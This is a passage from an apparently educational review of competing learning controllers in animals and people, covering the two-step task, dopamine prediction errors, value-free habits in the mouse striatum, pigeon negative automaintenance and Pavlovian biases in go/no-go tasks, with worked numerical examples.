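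A scanner signal from the striatum combines activity from several sources, so this result cannot show that dopamine neurons carry planned values. Single-neuron recordings are more specific. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* recorded from four brain areas in monkeys. Some information appeared in every area, but model-based information was stronger in the anterior cingulate cortex and in the caudate, a part of the striatum.

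### How disagreement affects the decision

Most models of the task calculate the two sets of values separately and add them. Lei and Solway (2022), in *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, asked whether disagreement between the controllers also changes how people decide. They analysed data from 553 people. Three datasets (115, 175 and 84 people) came from the original task, and a fourth (179 people) came from a newer version in which each first choice always leads to the same screen and planning earns noticeably more.

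They measured disagreement in two ways. Value conflict is the size of the gap between the two controllers' preferences:

value conflict = |(planned A − planned B) − (cached A − cached B)|

Action conflict is binary and occurs when the controllers favour different actions. After the rare transition in the example, value conflict is |−0.1 − 0.25| = 0.35, and there is action conflict. After the usual transition, value conflict is |0.1 − 0.25| = 0.15, and there is no action conflict because both controllers favour A.

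Lei and Solway related these measures to behaviour using a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a noisy build-up of evidence that ends at one of two boundaries. Cached and planned values each push the evidence towards one option, and the model estimates how strongly. The distance between the boundaries represents caution, since boundaries that are further apart require more evidence before a choice. The model uses response times as well as choices, so it can distinguish a cautious decision from one in which the evidence is weak.

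Lei and Solway based their prediction on research using tasks such as the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of the ink while ignoring a word that names a different colour. In these tasks, conflict seems to trigger more control over the automatic response. Lei and Solway therefore expected larger value conflict to strengthen planning, or to weaken model-free control, when the controllers favoured different actions. They saw little reason for any change when both controllers favoured the same action.

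They found the opposite for planning. When the controllers favoured the same action, planning was weaker with greater value conflict in all four datasets. When they favoured different actions, this pattern appeared in the three datasets from the original task but not clearly in the newer one. Value conflict had no significant effect on the strength of model-free control in any dataset. Caution was higher with greater value conflict in three of the four datasets, whether or not there was action conflict. Action conflict itself had smaller and less consistent effects, and caution tended to be lower when it was present.

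Lei and Solway could not find a good reason for this behavior. Planning earns almost no extra reward in the original task, so abandoning it when the controllers favor different choices might save time. But when the controllers agree, planning speeds up the decision, and people still planned less as value conflict grew.

Value conflict is also hard to separate from the difference between the cached values. In the original task, each first choice can lead to either screen, so the planned values of the two choices differ by only four tenths as much as the values of the screens. Most of the value conflict therefore comes from the difference between the cached values, and the correlation between the two was above 0.9. Lei and Solway got similar results when they replaced value conflict with the difference between values within each controller. People may plan less whenever their cached values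 strongly favour one option, even if planning favours it too. That would still be an interaction between the controllers, but not a response to conflict.

### Other ways to produce the same choices

Everything so far assumes that the task can tell planning from model-free control. Critics have shown that each can look like the other.

Some model-free strategies resemble planning. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes an agent that uses the last trial as a cue. It learns by trial and error that choosing B tends to be rewarded after a coin on the pink screen. In the worked trial it would choose B, as a planner would, without predicting where B leads. Another agent infers which screen is currently more rewarding and makes a fixed choice for each. Standard analyses classify both agents as planners.

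The original task also gives people little reason to plan. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner won on 55.7% of trials, a simple model-free agent on 55.8%, and an agent that chose at random at both steps on 50%. In a simplified version of the task, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%, but the model-free agent's choices could look planned in the most common analysis.

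Planning can resemble model-free control, too. Dezfouli and Balleine argue that people combine actions into sequences, as when tying a shoelace, and plan which sequence to start. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, explain how this could mislead researchers. Suppose a person decides in advance on "A, then the left-hand option" and does so whichever screen appears. A win makes the whole sequence seem worth repeating, so the person chooses A again even after a rare transition, as a model-free learner would.

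This explanation works because every win in the original task ends with the same picture of money, whichever route led to it. Morris and Cushman ran two experiments with payoffs from −5 to 5, meant to make people think of each second choice as leading to its own outcome. A planner using sequences would then behave differently from a model-free learner. The experiments produced evidence that people use sequences, but also that they use model-free control over single actions. The evidence of model-free control is some of the best support for cached values in people, though it depends on participants having pictured the new task as intended.

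People may also misunderstand the task. Feher da Silva and Hare changed the instructions after seeing effects of reward that neither kind of learning could explain, as they recount in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*. In *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners in the two-stage task* (2019), they replaced abstract symbols and percentages with a story about causes and effects in a physical system, and participants behaved almost like pure planners. In simulations, agents that only planned but had a mistaken model of the task looked like a mixture of the two controllers.

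If Feher da Silva and Hare are right, the usual mixture of planned and remembered values may come from a single planner with an inaccurate model of the task. However, their results do not show that every earlier participant was confused, and better instructions might also have led people to rely less on a model-free system that they do have. At the opposite extreme, *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) found no evidence of planning on a two-step task in patients with brain damage or in healthy people, although everyone performed better than chance.

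Recent reanalyses raise another problem, because some choices fit neither controller. Earlier work had linked compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts to weaker planning on the two-step task. In *The choice-wide behavioral association study*, Kastner, Yokota and colleagues (2026) examined 408 sequences of up to four choices in the same data and found 31 that were more common or less common in people with these symptoms. Many of the more common sequences involved winning after a usual transition and then switching to the other first option. In the second row of the worked example, that would mean choosing B even though both sets of values favour A.

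The standard mixture model did not reproduce this pattern. It wrongly predicted that people with more symptoms would also switch more often after failing to win. Kastner and colleagues then simulated people who differed only in how often they made these odd switches. They fitted the standard model to 50 simulated datasets and found a statistically significant link between symptoms and weak planning in 86% of them, although the simulated people did not differ in planning. A low planning weight in the standard model may therefore reflect something other than weak planning.

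In another reanalysis, *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) used a computer-guided search to revise the model and proposed that the weight on planning changes from trial to trial. If so, a single weight for each person cannot show when control shifts from one controller to the other.

### The four tests in the two-step task

The case for a shared reward is stronger here than in rats. Both controllers in the model learn from the same coins, and in Lei and Solway's equations they share the stored values of the options on the second screen. They differ only in how they use those values to judge the first choice. Nobody has shown that the brain divides the work as these equations do.

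In the fitted model, the two controllers favoured different actions on fewer than 40% of trials in each of Lei and Solway's datasets. Researchers have to infer how each controller ranks the actions, because they see only one choice per trial. A single planner with a mistaken model of the task could make much the same choices, even though it would have only one ranking at any moment.

The task provides weaker evidence than the lesion experiments that each controller can drive behaviour. A weight of 0.39 comes from blending two sets of values to predict someone's choices, and neither set has been shown to be sufficient alone. Model-free influence almost disappeared after the story-like instructions, and planning was undetectable in the 2025 patient study, but these results came from different people doing different versions of the task. The experiments by Morris and Cushman do support a real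 influence of cached values, because they rule out the most obvious way planning could produce the same choices.

A disagreement between the controllers can end quickly. Suppose that after the worked trial the person chooses B, reaches the pink screen, picks the same option and wins again. The cached value of B rises to 0.75. In Lei and Solway's version of the model, the values of unchosen options drift back towards 0.5, so A falls to 0.625 and both controllers now favour B. But almost a third of transitions are rare, and the chances of winning keep changing, so new disagreements arise throughout the task. Practice does not seem to shift the balance between the controllers much. Daw, Gershman and colleagues found no trend towards habit over 201 trials, and *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* reports the same for training on the task. These results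 are compatible with the uncertainty rule, which predicts that planning will keep its influence when rewards keep changing.

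## Mice whose dopamine carries more than one teaching signal

In the usual model of the two-step task, planned and cached values both depend on the same coins, but the model does not specify which signals the brain uses to learn from them. Many neuroscientists used to assume that dopamine neurons send the same reward prediction error to the whole striatum, so that any controller there would learn from it. Recordings from rodents have undermined this assumption. The strongest evidence against it comes from mice that learned to turn left or right after a sound. One part of their striatum received bursts of dopamine that depended on how predictable the mouse's own movement was, and hardly at all on reward. If habits form through a signal like this, they need not be estimates of reward.

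### Why neuroscientists link dopamine to reward errors

In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) describe how Schultz, Dayan and Montague matched recordings from monkeys to reinforcement learning theory in 1997. Dopamine neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or an unexpected cue that predicted reward. Their firing did not change when a fully expected reward arrived, and it fell when an expected reward failed to arrive. The reward prediction error δ behaves the same way. But only 55 to 80% of the recorded neurons showed this pattern, which left open the possibility that dopamine also carries other signals.

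A procedure called blocking separates prediction error from reward. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which monkeys first learned that cue A predicted juice. The experimenters then presented A together with a new cue, X, and gave the same juice. On other trials they gave juice after two new cues, B and Y. X and Y both preceded juice, but the monkeys already expected the juice that followed A and X. The monkeys later responded more to Y than to X, and their dopamine neurons responded strongly to Y but not to X.

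These recordings show only correlations, but later experiments changed the signal directly. Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats as the expected reward arrived after A and X, and the rats then did learn about X. In another experiment, briefly silencing dopamine neurons during an expected reward made the preceding cues less effective, as a disappointing reward would have. So increases and decreases in dopamine activity can both drive learning, at least about cues for reward.

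### The error a planner needs

A planner can learn which action leads where from state prediction errors. Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010), in *States versus Rewards*, looked for these in the human brain. They defined the error as

δ(state) = 1 − T

where T is the probability that the learner had given to the state it then reached. Suppose someone thinks that pressing left leads to each of two pictures half the time, and the first picture appears. The error is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the estimate for the first picture rises to 0.6 and the estimate for the second falls to 0.4. Reward does not enter the calculation.

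The 18 participants first spent 80 trials pressing the buttons they were told to press, moving through a series of pictures without any reward. The experimenters then revealed that the three final pictures were worth 0, 10 and 25 cents, and participants chose freely for another 80 trials. A purely model-free learner would have learned nothing from the first session. On the first free choice, 13 of the 18 took the better option. This is only slightly better than guessing, but a second analysis gave stronger evidence that participants had learned from the first session. A model of their later choices fitted better with the order in which each person had actually seen the pictures than with 99.6% of 1,000 shuffled orders.

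State prediction errors correlated with activity in two areas of the cortex, the intraparietal sulcus and the lateral prefrontal cortex, even in the session without rewards. Reward prediction errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, where the researchers found no such correlation for state errors. This suggested a neat division in which dopamine and the striatum handle reward and the cortex learns the map.

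Experiments with rats do not fit that division. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly presented 14 rats with two pairs of neutral cues, A followed by B and C followed by D. At first every cue produced a burst of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. The bursts shrank with repetition, but those to B and D shrank faster and further than those to A and C. Fading novelty cannot explain the difference, because the rats had encountered all four cues equally often, but only B and D were predicted by another cue.

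When the researchers reversed the order of the cues in another 5 rats, the bursts to B and D came back immediately. In 6 more rats, they swapped the pairings so that D followed A and B followed C, and the bursts also returned. The dorsomedial striatum, which rats need for goal-directed action, showed a similar but slower decline in the original 14 rats.

The rats had evidently learned the pairs. After B had come to predict food, six rats with normal brain function went to the food port more during A than during C, although neither A nor C had ever preceded food. The recordings show that dopamine can carry an error about events without reward, even in the region best known for reward errors. This makes it easier to understand why Daw and colleagues found planning reflected in striatal signals during the two-step task. The recordings do not prove that dopamine caused the rats to learn the pairs,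 but Costa and colleagues cite earlier evidence that activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons affects such learning. The recordings also do not contradict the human scans, since scanners measure blood oxygen and not dopamine.

### Habits that store no value

The habit system may depend even less on reward. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, propose that it records only which actions the animal usually takes in each situation. On this view, model-free and model-based learning both belong to the goal-directed system, because both estimate reward. One reason they give is that damage to some brain areas mainly impairs habits and damage to others mainly impairs goal-directed actions, whereas scans tend to find model-free and model-based signals in the same areas, mostly ones that goal-directed behaviour depends on.

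A few symbols make the difference from a cached value clear. For a choice that brings its reward immediately, the two updates are:

habit strength: H ← H + α(a − H)

cached value: Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here α is the learning rate and r is the reward. The term a is 1 for the action the animal took and 0 for the other available actions. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes habit updates of this kind as depending on the decisions themselves, not on their consequences.

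Suppose a mouse goes left four times in a row and finds water only on the first two trips. Both numbers start at 0.5, and α is 0.2. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* also starts habit strengths at 0.5 in its version of the rule.

| Trip to the left | Reward | Habit strength | Cached value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
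| Second | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Third | 0 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The two learners are indistinguishable while going left brings water. Once the water stops, the cached value of going left falls, but the habit grows stronger because the mouse is still going left.

A learner like this could not find food by itself. It is useful only because it counts every action, including those the goal-directed system chose. Miller and colleagues describe behaviours as "passed on" from one system to the other. They simulated an agent for which action A was rewarded half the time and B never, then swapped the reward rates after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon preferred B, but the habit system changed only much later, when the agent had begun to choose B consistently.

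*Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (Bogacz, 2020) models how dopamine might support this arrangement. In this model, dopamine neurons serving the goal-directed system signal the difference between actual and expected reward, while those serving the habit system signal the difference between the chosen action and the habitual one. Early in training, the goal-directed system makes most of the choices and the habit system cannot predict them, so the habit system's errors are large. The errors shrink as it learns to copy those choices.

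The habit is a starting guess about what to do, which the goal-directed system adjusts according to expected reward. Each has more influence the more certain it is. Certainty also determined which controller acted in the model by Daw, Niv and Dayan, but both controllers in that model estimated reward.

Bogacz simulated an agent that learned the correct action for each of two signals and then had to reverse them after 150 trials. For about 20 trials after the reversal, the agent kept making the old choices, which strengthened the old habits. Even after the goal-directed system had learned the new rule, the wrong action was stronger early in a trial because the habit system was faster. The right action became stronger later in the trial, much as people in forced-response experiments needed extra time to produce a new response. The model also predicts that the habit system's dopamine neurons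 should become more active after a reversal, when the agent starts to choose actions it does not usually take.

### Dopamine in the tail of the striatum

When Miller and Bogacz proposed their theories, there was little direct evidence that dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting actions. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues found such evidence in mice, reported in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025). A thirsty mouse put its nose into a central port and heard half a second of overlapping tones. It could get a drop of water from a port on one side if most of the tones were low, or from a port on the other side if most were high.

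The researchers measured dopamine in the ventral striatum of 7 mice and in the tail of the striatum, at its rear end, in 10, though some analyses used fewer mice. Dopamine in the ventral striatum rose with reward and dipped when reward was missing. In the tail, dopamine rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording, and reward had little effect. The sounds had no effect there when played without the usual movement.

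A signal that accompanies movement might simply cause or reflect that movement. An action prediction error should also depend on whether the situation made the movement predictable. The researchers tested this in several ways.

| Change | Ventral striatum, response to the sound | Tail, response to the movement |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse learns the task | Grows | Shrinks |
| The mouse repeats its last choice for that sound | Larger | Smaller |
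| An unfamiliar noise replaces the sound for that movement | Smaller | Larger |
| The port begins to give more water | Changes with expected value | No significant change |

The ventral signal behaves like an expectation of reward, and the tail signal like surprise at the mouse's own action. Changes in speed and turning angle did not account for the decline in the tail signal. Models based on movement alone, novelty or salience could each explain some of these results, but none explained all of them.

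The researchers left out eight mice because their recordings, aimed at the tail, responded to reward. Microscopy showed that the fibres had missed the tail in all six mice they checked, which is a good reason to exclude those six. But choosing recordings partly by their lack of a reward response weakens the evidence that the tail ignores reward. The effects of practice and of the unfamiliar noise don't have this problem.

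To test whether the signal drives learning, the researchers used light to release extra dopamine on one side of the tail when the sound called for a turn to the opposite side, using a lower power in 10 mice and a higher power in 7. Over a session, the mice became more likely to turn to the side opposite the stimulation. The light did not change the choice on the trial when it was on, so it affected learning rather than directly pushing the mouse to one side. Releasing dopamine in the tail when the mouse reached the water port had no effect, and mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received the stimulation. In 4 mice, the researchers also looked at natural variation in the signal and found that mice were more likely to repeat a choice after a larger burst in the tail.

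Damage to the tail before training slowed learning and lowered the mice's best performance (11 damaged mice and 10 controls). Destroying only its dopamine supply had the same effects (9 mice and 5 controls). In trained mice, temporarily shutting down the tail impaired performance, while shutting down the dorsomedial striatum did not, though that comparison included only 5 and 3 mice.

Greenstreet and colleagues use a model to explain why mice without a signal that ignores reward were worse at earning reward. The model adds together the outputs of two controllers. One is an actor and critic that learn from reward prediction errors, and the other learns from action prediction errors. The second never rose above chance by itself, because it began by choosing left and right equally often and could only reinforce that mixture. The first could learn the task alone, but the two together learned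 faster, because once reward had made the correct turn more common, repetition strengthened it further.

In the same model, control can pass from one system to the other without an arbitrator. The researchers made the actor's learned preferences fade when reward errors were small, so as the mouse mastered the task, the actor gradually lost its preferences and the habit system took over. The model does not prove that this transfer happens, because the transfer follows from the assumption that the preferences fade. But in a further experiment that supports it, silencing neurons in the tail had little effect early in training and began to bias choices consistently only once mice were right on more than about 65% of trials.

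### Other regions, other errors

The tail is a small part of the striatum, and the lesion studies of habits in rats mostly concern the dorsolateral part. Tsutsui-Kimura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions*, recorded from dopamine axons in the dorsolateral part in 6 mice, the dorsomedial part in 7 and the ventral striatum in 9, while the mice chose between two water ports according to a smell. Reward prediction errors explained most of the activity in all three regions, although the researchers had expected the regions to differ.

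One difference was that dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum rose when rewards were better than expected but did not dip when they were worse. A controller that learned from this signal would raise its values readily but lower them slowly, so it might persist with an action that no longer brought reward. This would explain some of the stubbornness of habits while still treating them as cached values. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* describes another difference: dorsolateral dopamine matches the reward minus a prediction based only on the current stimulus, leaving out other information that the animal uses. Learners that differed in these ways would receive different errors from the same reward.

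Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that movement-related dopamine in parts of the striatum other than the tail may also signal action prediction errors. But they recorded dopamine responses to reward just in front of the tail. The tail itself probably has more than one signal. Other laboratories have found that dopamine there responds to air puffs and loud sounds and helps animals avoid threats. Greenstreet and colleagues also saw dopamine responses to threats in the same mice whose dopamine signaled action prediction errors. Separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals.

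The claim that the brain's controllers all learn from one error signal is false, or at least much too simple. It is less certain that habits in general are value-free. There is good evidence that one system, in the tail of the mouse striatum, learns by repetition, but the dorsolateral striatum may combine repetition with reward.

### Reward at second hand

A value-free habit is a tendency left by earlier choices, so it doesn't share the planner's goal of estimating reward. A habit strength of 0.8 predicts only what the animal will do, whereas a cached value of 0.8 predicts reward and can be wrong about it. When a value-free habit opposes a plan, the animal therefore has only one estimate of the reward, rather than two that disagree.

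The tendency still began with reward. The mice turned left after a low tone because doing so had brought water, and the tail of the striatum then strengthened what they were already doing. Greenstreet and colleagues therefore suggest that the tail can be thought of as storing an action's long-term value, even though value never trained it directly. In this account, the habit system has no goal of its own, so if the mice had been working for food, it would have copied the actions that brought food.

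This dependence on reward can fail because the habit system learns to repeat an action whatever the reason the animal took it. The stimulation experiment showed this when extra dopamine in the tail gave mice a side preference that the water had not taught them. In ordinary training, one reward may ultimately train both controllers, but only as long as reward is what makes the animal repeat its actions.

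The mouse experiments also did not test for conflict between the two systems. Greenstreet and colleagues neither devalued the water nor reversed the rule, so nothing in the task would have led the two systems to favour different turns. The disagreement appears in the simulations by Miller and Bogacz, and the recordings make the mechanism behind it more plausible but do not show it operating.

If the mechanism is right, it also affects how long a disagreement can last. Each failed trip into the closed road lowered the driver's cached value for that turn, but it would have strengthened the habit of taking it. The habit would begin to weaken only after planning or a cached value made the driver go the other way. Greenstreet and colleagues cite work on the corresponding part of the primate brain in which learned links between stimuli and actions lasted more than 100 days without reinforcement.

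## Pigeons and people who act when waiting would pay

An animal can lose reward because its cached values are out of date, or because it is acting from a value-free habit, which doesn't depend on reward. It can also lose reward while predicting it correctly. For example, a pigeon that has learned that a light comes before food will peck the light, and it may keep pecking after an experimenter arranges for every peck to cancel the food.

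The usual explanation involves two controllers. The instrumental controller, which includes planning and cached action values, learns from consequences to favour whichever action brings more reward. The Pavlovian controller learns only which cues predict reward or punishment, and its responses to those cues are innate. *Reframing dopamine* describes these responses as approach and engagement for cues that predict something good, and withdrawal and inhibition for cues that predict something bad.

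One learned value can serve both controllers. The instrumental controller judges actions against the value of the light. If a peck leads to less food than the light had predicted, the prediction error is negative and pecking becomes less attractive. But the same value also triggers approach, which is stronger when the predicted reward is larger. Both effects encourage action when acting earns food, but they conflict under an omission schedule, in which an animal gets food only if it does not act.

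### Pecks that cancel food

Pigeons will peck a light that merely comes before food. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes an experiment in which Brown and Jenkins lit a key and then delivered grain whatever the bird did. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key within 160 trials, and most began between the 20th and 40th trials.

In *Auto-maintenance in the pigeon*, Williams and Williams (1969) changed the procedure so that a peck turned off the light and cancelled the food for that trial, which is known as negative automaintenance. According to *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014), most of the pigeons kept pecking, though less than before, and lost a good deal of food. When a second key was available that had no effect on the food, birds that could not stop pecking could still move their pecks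 to it, so they evidently found it easier to learn where to peck than to learn not to peck.

Since a peck never brought food on the same trial, food could not have rewarded the pecks directly. But each peck turned off the light, which the birds may have found rewarding. Schwartz tested this in *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking* by leaving the light on after a peck. The pigeons still pecked on 50 to 66% of trials.

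Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, showed that the birds had noticed that pecking lost them food. They gave each pigeon two kinds of trial. A peck cancelled the food on red-key trials but made no difference on white-key trials. The experimenters matched the frequency of food on white to what the bird was earning on red, so the two colours predicted food equally often. All eight pigeons pecked much more on white, and they preferred white when both keys lit up together. When the experimenters swapped the colours, the birds' behaviour shifted too.

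This is the most informative of the pigeon experiments because it shows both controllers affecting the same bird's behaviour. The colours predicted the same amount of food, so the difference between red and white must come from learning what pecks do. The remaining pecks on red must have another source, most likely a tendency to approach a cue for food.

Researchers disagree about how long such pecking lasts. Sanabria and colleagues, in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (2006), gave twelve pigeons 17 to 27 sessions in which pecking cancelled the food, and pecking almost disappeared, falling to an average of 1.3 pecks a minute. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the results differ because some pigeons are more strongly attracted to cues than others. They simulated an agent that adds together the outputs of a planner and a system that draws it toward cues for reward.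 With a large weight on the second system, the agent behaved like the pigeons in the 1969 experiment, and with a small weight, like those in the later one. This shows only that individual differences could explain the discrepancy, because they chose the weights by hand to fit the results. The procedures also differed, since in the later experiment the light stayed on for a fixed time whether or not the bird pecked.

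### A retreating food cart and a pig with a coin

As *Overcoming Pavlovian bias in semantic space* recounts, Hershberger (1986) put chicks on a track with a food cart that moved in the same direction as the chick at twice its speed. A 10-centimetre step towards the food therefore widened the gap by 10 centimetres, and a chick could reach the food only by backing away. The chicks could not learn to do this. The result is ambiguous on its own, since they might have failed because the food drew them forward or because the reversed rule was too strange to learn. The pigeons had a simpler task, since they only had to leave a key alone.

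Keller and Marian Breland trained animals commercially for fairs, shop windows and television. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes failures among the more than 6,000 animals they had worked with. They taught a raccoon to put coins in a box for food. It had trouble letting go of a single coin, and when given two it rubbed them together for seconds or even minutes. The rubbing got worse although it earned no food. Pigs quickly learned to carry large wooden coins to a bank, but over weeks or months one pig after another began to drop the coins, root at them and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and could no longer earn enough food in a day.

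The Brelands called this instinctive drift, because each species had slipped into its natural way of getting food. Later researchers count it as an effect of Pavlovian control, in which the animal treated the coin like food because the coin had come to predict food. These are trainers' reports, picked from a longer list of failures, with no comparison groups. However, the rooting became more intense when the Brelands made the animals hungrier, which helps to rule out laziness.

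### People who have to wait for a reward

*The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv, Seymour and Daw, 2006) offers a computational account of such failures, which it illustrates with negative automaintenance. As *Aversive Pavlovian Responses Affect Human Instrumental Motor Performance* (Rigoli, Pavone and Pezzulo, 2012) summarises the idea, flexible instrumental responses and rigid Pavlovian ones can be active together, and the Pavlovian ones help when the two agree and do harm when they conflict.

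Most tasks cannot reveal this in people because they reward action. In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012) varied whether a person had to act separately from whether they could win a reward or avoid a punishment. Each of four abstract images stood for one combination. After the image, a circle appeared on one side of the screen, and the person either pressed the button for that side within a second ("go") or did nothing ("no-go").

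| Condition | Correct choice | What it usually brings | Built-in tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to win | Press | A gain of £1 | Press (helps) |
| Go to avoid losing | Press | No loss | Hold back (hinders) |
| No-go to win | Wait | A gain of £1 | Press (hinders) |
| No-go to avoid losing | Wait | No loss | Hold back (helps) |

The 47 participants had to discover the correct choice for each image by trial and error. The correct choice brought the better outcome 80% of the time, compared with 20% for the wrong choice. Each participant had 60 trials per condition.

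People learned equally well from gains and losses overall, and they did better when they had to press than when they had to wait. But they learned to press better when pressing earned a gain, and to wait better when waiting avoided a loss. Only 26 of the 47 met the researchers' standard for mastering all four conditions. In a later experiment, reported in *The Neural Correlates of Individual Differences in Reinforcement Learning during Pain Avoidance*, accuracy was 81.1% in go to win and 65.1% in no-go to win. Some people do much worse than chance in no-go to win, according to *Action versus valence in decision making*, a review by Guitart-Masip, Duzel and colleagues (2014).

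### The model in numbers

The model that best explained the 2012 results gives each choice a weight, and the choice with the higher weight is more likely:

weight of pressing = Q(press) + b + π × V(image)

weight of waiting = Q(wait)

Q is the learned value of an action. The constant b is a general tendency to press, whatever the image. V(image) is the average reward that has followed the image, regardless of what the person did, and π (pi) is the strength of the Pavlovian bias. The same outcomes update the action values and the image value at the same rate. If an image predicts losses, V is negative and the last term discourages pressing.

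Suppose someone is learning a no-go-to-win image. Some versions of the task use a coloured border to show which reward is on offer, so the image can have a high value before the person has worked out what to do. To keep the sums simple, let b be 0 and π be 0.5, and suppose the person always picks the option with the higher weight.

| Situation | Q(press) | Q(wait) | V(image) | Weight of pressing | Choice |
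|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person expects little from the image | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Wait |
| The person expects a reward | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Press |
| The person has fully learned the value of waiting | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Wait |

Only the expectation of reward changes between the first row and the second. It becomes more accurate, since a person who always waits will win 80% of the time, but this makes the choice worse. In the third row, further learning about waiting overcomes the bias.

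Learning never overcomes a stronger bias. Suppose π is 1 and the person knows the true values, 0.2 for pressing and 0.8 for waiting. The weight of pressing is 0.2 + V, so the person presses whenever V is above 0.6. Pressing usually fails, which lowers V. Once V is below 0.6, the person waits and wins more often, so V rises again. V settles around 0.6, the average reward of someone who presses on a third of trials and waits on the rest. The person still makes the wrong choice one time in three, even though all three values are correct. A pigeon that keeps pecking at a reduced rate could be in the same position, since the food it gets by holding back makes the light attractive again.

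In this simplified version, learning can overcome the bias only if π is below 0.75. Raab and Hartley (2020), in *Adolescents exhibit reduced Pavlovian biases on instrumental learning*, fitted the full model to 61 people aged 8 to 25. The median π was 1.39 in children, 0.23 in adolescents and 0.40 in adults. These medians suggest that a typical adult should eventually learn to wait and a typical child might not, though π varied widely among people of the same age.

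### A correct prediction and a wrong response

The driver kept favouring the closed road because a stored number was wrong, and each trip to the barrier reduced the error. Nothing similar can correct the pigeon's pecking. The light does predict food, and the bird's estimate of how much may be exact. The error lies in the step from "food is likely" to "peck", which no learning rule in the model adjusts. The term π × V contains no record of what pecking has led to, so pecking can weaken the response only indirectly, by losing the bird so much food that the light no longer predicts it well.

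So the two controllers can favour opposite actions even when both predict reward correctly. The instrumental controller estimates how much reward each action will bring, while the Pavlovian controller estimates how much the situation will bring.

This depends on the bias being a response to the image rather than a result of instrumental learning. *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Dorfman and Gershman, 2019) cites work by Swart and colleagues in which people learned faster from a rewarded press than from a rewarded wait. That difference would make someone press too often even without a Pavlovian controller. Swart's group concluded that uneven learning explains part of the bias, so the model above probably overestimates the Pavlovian share.

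### A sensible default?

Approaching signs of reward is usually a good idea. *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning* gives the example of berries, which people have to pick or buy to get. The 2014 review argues in evolutionary terms that an innate response is worth an occasional mistake in an unusual environment such as a laboratory, because it spares an animal from having to learn what to do about a mortal threat.

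Dorfman and Gershman turn this into a theory of how the brain arbitrates between the two controllers. In their theory, the Pavlovian controller predicts reward from the cue alone, and the instrumental controller predicts it from the cue and the action. The instrumental controller can capture more, but with little data it may mistake luck for a pattern. If actions make no difference to reward, the simpler Pavlovian controller predicts better. The brain should therefore weight Pavlovian control by the probability that reward is uncontrollable, and update that probability after each outcome.

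For example, suppose a person thinks reward is equally likely to be controllable or uncontrollable. The Pavlovian predictor gives a 50% chance of reward for this image, and the instrumental predictor gives 75% if the person waits. The person waits and wins. The Pavlovian predictor gave the win only two thirds of the probability that the instrumental predictor did (0.5/0.75), so the odds on "uncontrollable" fall from 1:1 to 2:3, and the Pavlovian weight drops from 0.5 to 0.4.

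Two online experiments tested the theory, with 185 and 129 people in the analyses. Participants learned to press for one shape (go-to-win) and not to press for another (no-go-to-win). For a third shape, pressing was rewarded 50% of the time (low control) or 80% (high control). The bias was the difference in accuracy between the first two shapes. In both experiments it was larger under low control, as the theory predicts, but the effects were small and only just statistically significant. The bias also shrank over the session.

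The theory gives a good reason for an animal to rely on Pavlovian predictions when it has little experience or little control, but it doesn't explain why a prediction of reward should favour acting over waiting. Dorfman and Gershman build in that preference by assigning the predicted reward to pressing and zero to waiting. A predictor that ignored actions would give no basis for choosing between them.

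The theory also implies that the bias should vanish with enough experience, because the instrumental predictor always eventually controls behavior. The near-disappearance of pecking in the 2006 study fits this. The Brelands' pigs do not, since they had full control over their food and still got steadily worse. Dorfman and Gershman leave negative automaintenance for future work. It is also unclear whether a default that is good on average creates a real conflict when it fails, and the same question arises for saving effort in general. In this case, at least, the pigeons in the red and white experiment had already learned that pecking left them worse off.

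### Rewards that are available now

Dayan and colleagues also suggested in 2006 that Pavlovian approach might explain some impatience. The sight of a drink could make someone reach for it even if they would rather be rested tomorrow.

Burghoorn, Scheres and colleagues (2024), in *Pavlovian impatience*, tested a version of this idea with 184 people. They first found, for each person, an amount of money today that was as attractive as €28 in 120 days. In a go/no-go task, people could then earn the immediate amount with two images and the delayed amount with two others. They pressed on an estimated 60% of trials for the immediate reward and 52% for the delayed one, although their earlier choices had valued the two equally.

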